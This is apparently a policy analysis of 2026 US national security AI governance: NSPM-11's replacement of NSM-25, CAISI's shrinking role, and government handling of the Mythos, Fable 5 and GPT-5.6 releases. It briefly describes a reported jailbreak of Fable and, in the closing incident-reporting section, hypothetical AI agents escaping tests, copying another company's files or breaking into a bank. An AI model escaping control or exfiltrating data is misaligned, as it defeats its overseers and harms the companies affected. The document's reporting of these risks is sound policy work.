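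It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without defining the phrase. The phrase most plausibly refers to the framework that the Biden White House published alongside the memorandum, which restricted how national security agencies could use AI. It probably does not cover AISI's draft guidance for developers or the 2024 agreement between DOE and Commerce, which both predate the memorandum.

Trump used NSPM-11 to gain more control over suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against NSPM-11's policies. These requirements closely match the administration's complaint in its dispute with Anthropic.

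An agency head may make an exception for up to a year but must report it in writing to the science adviser and the national security adviser within 30 days. Permitted reasons include testing and sharing threat intelligence, so the NSA, for example, could keep testing a model from a company the government had otherwise stopped dealing with.

These rules strengthen the government's position as a customer, which was its main way to influence a reluctant developer under NSM-25. But they are meant to keep models available, which could sometimes conflict with safety. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in a model the Pentagon relied on might need official approval before making a repair that materially changed the model.

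Trump addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials, including the head of the government's personnel office, but not Commerce Secretary Lutnick. CAISI kept the contact role that Lutnick had given it, but leaving him out meant that the Pentagon, DOE, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA could form their new security partnerships with AI companies without involving CAISI. They have to coordinate these contacts only "when practicable", and the memorandum does not specify who decides when that is.

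### Old and new owners

The table compares NSM-25's division of work with the arrangement after June 2026. It covers only the public text of the orders, because both memoranda provided for a classified annex.

| Role | Under NSM-25 | After June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with developers | AISI, later CAISI, as the primary contact | CAISI, by the Commerce Secretary's decision; Treasury, NSA and CISA for the cyber review; Pentagon, DOE, Director of National Intelligence and NSA for security partnerships |
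| Cyber testing | AISI for open tests, NSA for secret ones | NSA's director decides which models are covered; Treasury, NSA and CISA run the framework; CAISI can still test by agreement with companies |
| Nuclear and radiological testing | DOE, mainly through NNSA | No presidential order; DOE can continue under its own legal powers |
| Chemical and biological testing | AISI for open tests; DOE, Homeland Security and AISI to plan secret ones, and DOE to run a pilot | No presidential order; CAISI and DOE can continue with companies' consent |
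| Testing of autonomy | AISI for open tests, nobody for secret ones | No presidential order; CAISI can continue with companies' consent |
| Intelligence on foreign threats | Director of National Intelligence and National Security Council staff, with other agencies | Director of National Intelligence, with a wider focus on foreign AI |
| Reports to the President | AISI and DOE, yearly, through the national security adviser | No regular report on models |

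CAISI was still doing open tests in the summer of 2026, and the AI Action Plan recommended that it lead them. But the recommendation sets no deadline, and testing for risks other than hacking now depends on the departments' own priorities. If Congress cut CAISI's budget or a new Secretary lost interest in biology, no presidential order would require anyone to take over the work.

The cyber row shows the opposite change. Under NSM-25, the NSA was to test models and send the results to AISI. Under EO 14409, the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, but he can't make its developer submit it.

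The new orders do not give anyone AISI's old duty to warn a developer when any agency finds that the developer's model could seriously harm the public. Under EO 14409, agencies share their cyber assessments with developers "as appropriate". If DOE found that a model gave useful help with a nuclear weapon, it could tell the developer directly or through CAISI, but neither document assigns that task.

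NSPM-11 also changes who receives agencies' work. Under NSM-25, reports on models went through the national security adviser. Under NSPM-11, the new standard testing methods go to the science adviser and the national cyber director. The joint strategy for managing AI risks goes to those two officials as well as the budget director and the national security adviser. NSPM-11 does not require anyone to report to the President on the dangers of particular models.

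### The September and October deadlines

NSPM-11 set most of its deadlines at 90 or 120 days. By 3 September 2026:

- the Pentagon had to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons
- the Committee on National Security Systems and the budget office had to issue their policy on AI in national security systems
- the science adviser and the budget office had to plan secure computing facilities, including a range for testing AI
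- the classified annex was due.

By 3 October, agencies had to form the partnerships with companies, submit the testing methods and the risk strategy, speed up the purchase of models from several suppliers, and start sharing AI data and models with one another. They also had to develop a training course and begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts.

It is unclear whether the agencies met any of these deadlines. The annex is secret, and officials review the testing methods before any publication. The directive on autonomous weapons should be easier to check, because the Pentagon published earlier versions. An AI company might announce a partnership to reassure customers, or keep it quiet so that foreign spies do not learn of it.

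### The administration's reasons and its critics

In its fact sheet on NSPM-11, the White House called NSM-25 "outdated" and said it had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single suppliers. The fact sheet gives no example of an ideological mandate, but the phrase probably refers to Biden's requirements on discrimination, privacy and human rights.

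The complaint about suppliers is hard to accept as stated. The same fact sheet cites as an achievement the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement of agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. NSM-25 was still in force then, so it evidently did not stop the government from using several suppliers. It would be fairer to say that NSM-25 did too little to protect agencies from a supplier withdrawing its model or limiting its use, a risk that the dispute with Anthropic had turned into a practical problem.

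Neither complaint is about testing models for dangers to the public. The White House could have kept section 3.3 while replacing the rules on adoption, and the fact sheet does not explain why it didn't. Perhaps officials thought EO 14409 and Lutnick's instructions to CAISI already covered what was worth keeping. That would better explain their handling of cyber risks than of biological risks.

Critics of NSPM-11 have mostly written about the government's own use of AI, as many critics of NSM-25 did in 2024. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* acknowledges that the memorandum requires respect for constitutional rights and privacy but complains that it gives agencies little guidance on how to do this. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed,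 according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

Other reactions were friendlier. Rocco, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the updated military policies and the plans to recruit technical staff. These judgments don't really contradict EPIC's, since an agency can hire excellent engineers and still lack clear rules on surveillance.

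### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October, five days after AI executives signed a voluntary self-policing accord at the White House. He chose Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence two months earlier, to lead it. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later served as the federal prosecutor in Manhattan (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). The force's name follows the terminology set by Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, which also led to CAISI's latest name.

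Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names three other members: Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the personnel office. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong. Neither account lists Lutnick or anyone from his testing office. The force will deal with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and critical infrastructure operators, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

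Clayton's appointment combines two jobs that NSM-25 had largely kept apart. Under Biden, the Director of National Intelligence watched foreign threats to AI companies, and a civilian standards office dealt with the companies themselves. Clayton now does the first job as Director and coordinates much of the second as head of the force. This could help companies get warnings about foreign spies more quickly, but it could also make them reluctant to be frank. The announcement did not give the intelligence agencies any new legal power over American companies.

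Other departments have begun to organize around the force. The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the department's task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as its main contact with Clayton's group.

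Clayton's group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. If the period began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the group will also examine how companies report hacks and other incidents involving AI, and whether the government could respond better with its existing powers. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

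## Who decided about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 in 2026

Between April and July 2026, senior officials intervened three times in the release of AI models that they feared would help hackers. In April the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Claude Mythos Preview. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month, White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Only the June order against Anthropic was legally binding, and Commerce probably based it on export law rather than on NSM-25 or its replacements. CAISI did some of the testing but did not make the decisions.

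### Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before the government asked it to. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to companies including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco to look for flaws in their own products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). More than 40 organizations received it. Anthropic also briefed CISA and NIST, a company official said in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that an Anthropic co-founder later confirmed the company had briefed the administration.

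Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, led the government's response, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Axios cites. The government now wanted to use Anthropic's model even though it had blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk. By 16 April the two sides were negotiating federal access, unnamed sources said in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a meeting at the White House the next day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) quotes friendly statements from both sides. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he said, "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

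CISA had received a briefing but couldn't use Mythos. Other agencies were already using it, two unnamed sources told Mitchell on 21 April. By late June CISA was testing it too, The Next Web (2026) reported. Federal technology officials were also complaining privately that Cairncross's office had not adequately briefed them on using Mythos to scan for vulnerabilities, according to Defense One (2026).

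At the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. It was worried about security and computing capacity. This account comes from an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic declined to comment. The objection had no reported legal basis. By June Anthropic had widened access to more companies and other countries, but it is unclear whether the White House had changed its mind.

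There is less public evidence about testing. Britain's AI Security Institute judged Mythos substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before. CAISI tested Mythos Preview sometime before July, when it published the model's scores in its report on GLM-5.2. It is unclear whether officials had those results in April.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Mythos 5 was the more capable successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was a version of it with extra safeguards, which Anthropic had released to the public. The main events ran as follows:

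- **Before the launch:** Anthropic, the US government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).
- **12 June:** At 5:21 pm Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of its own foreign employees. It shut both models down for everyone.
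- **Probably 15 June:** Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.
- **26 June:** Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected American organizations.
- **30 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic suspended access for Americans too because it could not quickly separate its customers by nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

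The government acted after a "trusted partner" reported a jailbreak that gave Fable abilities close to those of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work without a jailbreak. Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

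A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) concluded that Lutnick had most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

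Lutnick's letter of 30 June supports this reading, because he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. But the reported danger was hacking, which doesn't obviously fall under a power over weapons of mass destruction. Outsiders can't check what finding Commerce made while the order stays secret.

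Lutnick formally made the decision, but he seems to have had less influence than others involved. Transformer describes a struggle among people with access to the President, including former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. A Politico list of officials who joined the discussions, cited by Transformer, includes Cairncross and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at Commerce, but nobody from CAISI. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

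The government itself kept using the technology. The Next Web reported that the NSA had permission to keep running Mythos on classified networks while the restrictions were in force.

Anthropic got its models back after agreeing, according to Lutnick's letter, to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models". The last promise could prove the most important, because it gives officials a say in the release of models that did not exist when they sent the order.

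### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its models, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The next day news broke that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios attributed this to an unnamed source, but Reuters also traced the request to talks with the same offices, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

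OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June without naming the offices. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company first gave the model to a small group of customers, sent the government their names and received feedback. They describe these customers as "approved" by the government, while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation. Altman publicly objected to "the government picking the customers".

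The government wanted more caution than OpenAI's own rules required. OpenAI said Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6, had found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced a working attack. Sol therefore stayed below the level of cyber risk that OpenAI calls "critical".

On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. A source told Mitchell that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after CAISI tested the model, and that OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* for the German broadcaster DW, also reported that the White House had cleared the launch, but cited Axios, so this isn't independent confirmation.

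A White House official denied that there had been any clearance, telling Mitchell that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. This was legally correct for GPT-5.6, since no reported order prevented OpenAI from releasing it. But a week earlier Lutnick had written publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would be risky.

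### Whether CAISI's tests mattered

Transformer claims that CAISI played only a peripheral role in the decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and that its evaluations had little influence. The first half of the Anthropic episode fits this claim well. Officials had reportedly briefed Fall on the technology, and his office seems to have tested it days before the shutdown. Yet a report from Amazon prompted the shutdown order, and Anthropic received no written results. If a CAISI evaluation had persuaded Lutnick, he could have sent Anthropic the findings, as AISI did with its tests of Sonnet in 2024. CAISI might have confirmed Amazon's discovery privately, but Lutnick's public post does not mention the office.

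The claim is weaker for the restoration of access, because Fall's meetings gave CAISI a chance to influence the terms and Lutnick described two weeks of joint analysis with Anthropic. Transformer credits Bessent and Wiles with pushing Commerce to reopen access, but technical staff could still have worked out how to do it.

The two accounts conflict directly on GPT-5.6, because Mitchell's source describes CAISI as the government's tester. They can both be true if officials required a test but would have decided about the launch themselves, whatever the result. CAISI did not publish its findings, so outsiders don't know whether a bad score would have stopped the launch.

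Transformer also notes that the companies' documents on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This is useful evidence because anyone can check it, but CAISI may have found weaknesses that were not published. In June officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports, and the companies may have kept its findings confidential too.

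Most of what has been reported about who persuaded whom comes from unnamed sources. Lutnick's post, his letter and the companies' statements show that Commerce restricted Anthropic's models and later lifted the restrictions, and that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but they don't show why. On this evidence, CAISI had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models, and its influence on lifting the restrictions and on GPT-5.6 is uncertain.

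### The three cases and NSM-25

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of NSM-25 | In force until 5 June | Rescinded seven days before the order | Rescinded 20 days before news of the request |
| Source of the warning | Anthropic | Amazon, reportedly | OpenAI's previews for officials |
| Main government contacts | National cyber director and other White House officials; CISA and NIST for briefings | Commerce Secretary; CAISI for technical meetings | National cyber director's office, science office and Commerce Secretary; CAISI for tests |
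| Decision on release | Anthropic, with the White House opposing wider access | Commerce | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Legal authority | None reported | Probably the Export Control Reform Act | None reported |

Under NSM-25, AISI would have dealt with the developer, received the NSA's secret results and passed on any warning, and the developer would have decided what to do. The handling of Mythos Preview partly followed this route, since Anthropic briefed NIST, which houses CAISI. But officials could largely bypass the arrangement while it was still in force. CISA's lack of access broke no rule, because the memorandum had given it no models to test, and the White House broke none by objecting to the 70 additional organizations, because CAISI was the "primary" contact but not the only one.

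The memorandum's rescission on 5 June made less difference to Fable and Mythos 5 than its timing suggests. Biden had left the agencies' statutory powers untouched, so Lutnick could have sent the same letter a week earlier. Some of the testing before Fable's launch must also have happened while NSM-25 was in force. Under the memorandum, Commerce could have started with a private warning and recommended safeguards, but officials did not have to give a warning before using export controls.

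When news of the GPT-5.6 request broke, NSM-25 was gone and the framework under EO 14409 was not due for another 37 days. Officials improvised something close to that framework, in which a company gives a model to "trusted partners" before releasing it widely. The order has no public criteria for choosing those partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed this out in October and proposed that NIST publish criteria, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, so that an organization could tell whether it qualified.

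### Would stronger offices have made the decisions?

CAISI's role may have been small because it had no authority over companies or the White House. Commerce's export control officials did have legal power, and their department made the only binding decision. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute, and that the June order did not meet this standard.

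The two White House offices that approached OpenAI had no reported power over the release either, but the company did what they asked. The offices had the President's backing, and the government had recently acted against Anthropic. SiliconANGLE thought the confrontation had set the template for later releases. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. A request can work almost as well as a legal power if a company expects a binding order to follow a refusal. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance under the supposedly voluntary system.

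The other explanation is that the White House would have decided these cases however responsibility had been divided. It was never likely to leave a standards office in charge of a model that might help China break into American networks, made by a company already in a public fight with the Pentagon. Transformer's comparison with Britain gives this view some support. The British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers but seems to have more influence, partly because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

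The second explanation better accounts for who made the decisions. A stronger CAISI would still have answered to a Secretary whom the President can dismiss, and Wiles and Bessent would still have had views on what to do. But a law could have changed how officials decided. Congress could have required a government test of Amazon's jailbreak before any ban, a written explanation for Anthropic, and a way for the company to appeal. Any of these might have shown within days whether the jailbreak gave users something they couldn't already get from GPT-5.5.

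### Whom companies should tell about an incident

On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA jointly issued guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It is voluntary, and it divides reports among several offices, according to National Law Review (2026):

- **CISA** receives the cybersecurity reports that the law requires. Companies should also meet any duty to report to law enforcement.
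- **CAISSI and the NSA's center** both receive voluntary reports of "control incidents" and near misses, after the company has made any compulsory report.
- **The owners of affected systems** should hear from the company directly.

In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. If an outsider hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that, where appropriate, companies should tell the public as early as they can.

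If an agent escapes from a test and copies files from another company's server, the developer should tell that company, make any legally required report to CISA, and then send CAISSI and the NSA an account of what the agent did and why. If a monitor stopped the agent just before it escaped, the developer would normally need to contact only CAISSI and the NSA.

A company therefore has several contacts, with none in charge of the others. NSM-25's single primary contact was for testing models, so the guidance does not directly reverse it. There is also a reasonable case for dividing the reports, because CISA helps victims of cyberattacks while CAISSI and the NSA study how models behave. But the company has to decide during an emergency which kind of incident it has.

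Only a small part is compulsory for now. A rule under a 2022 law will require larger companies in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026) and will probably take effect in early 2027 (National Law Review, *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026). Even then, the duty to report will fall on the company that experiences the incident. If an escaped agent breaks into a bank, the bank would probably have to report it, but it is less clear that the agent's developer would.
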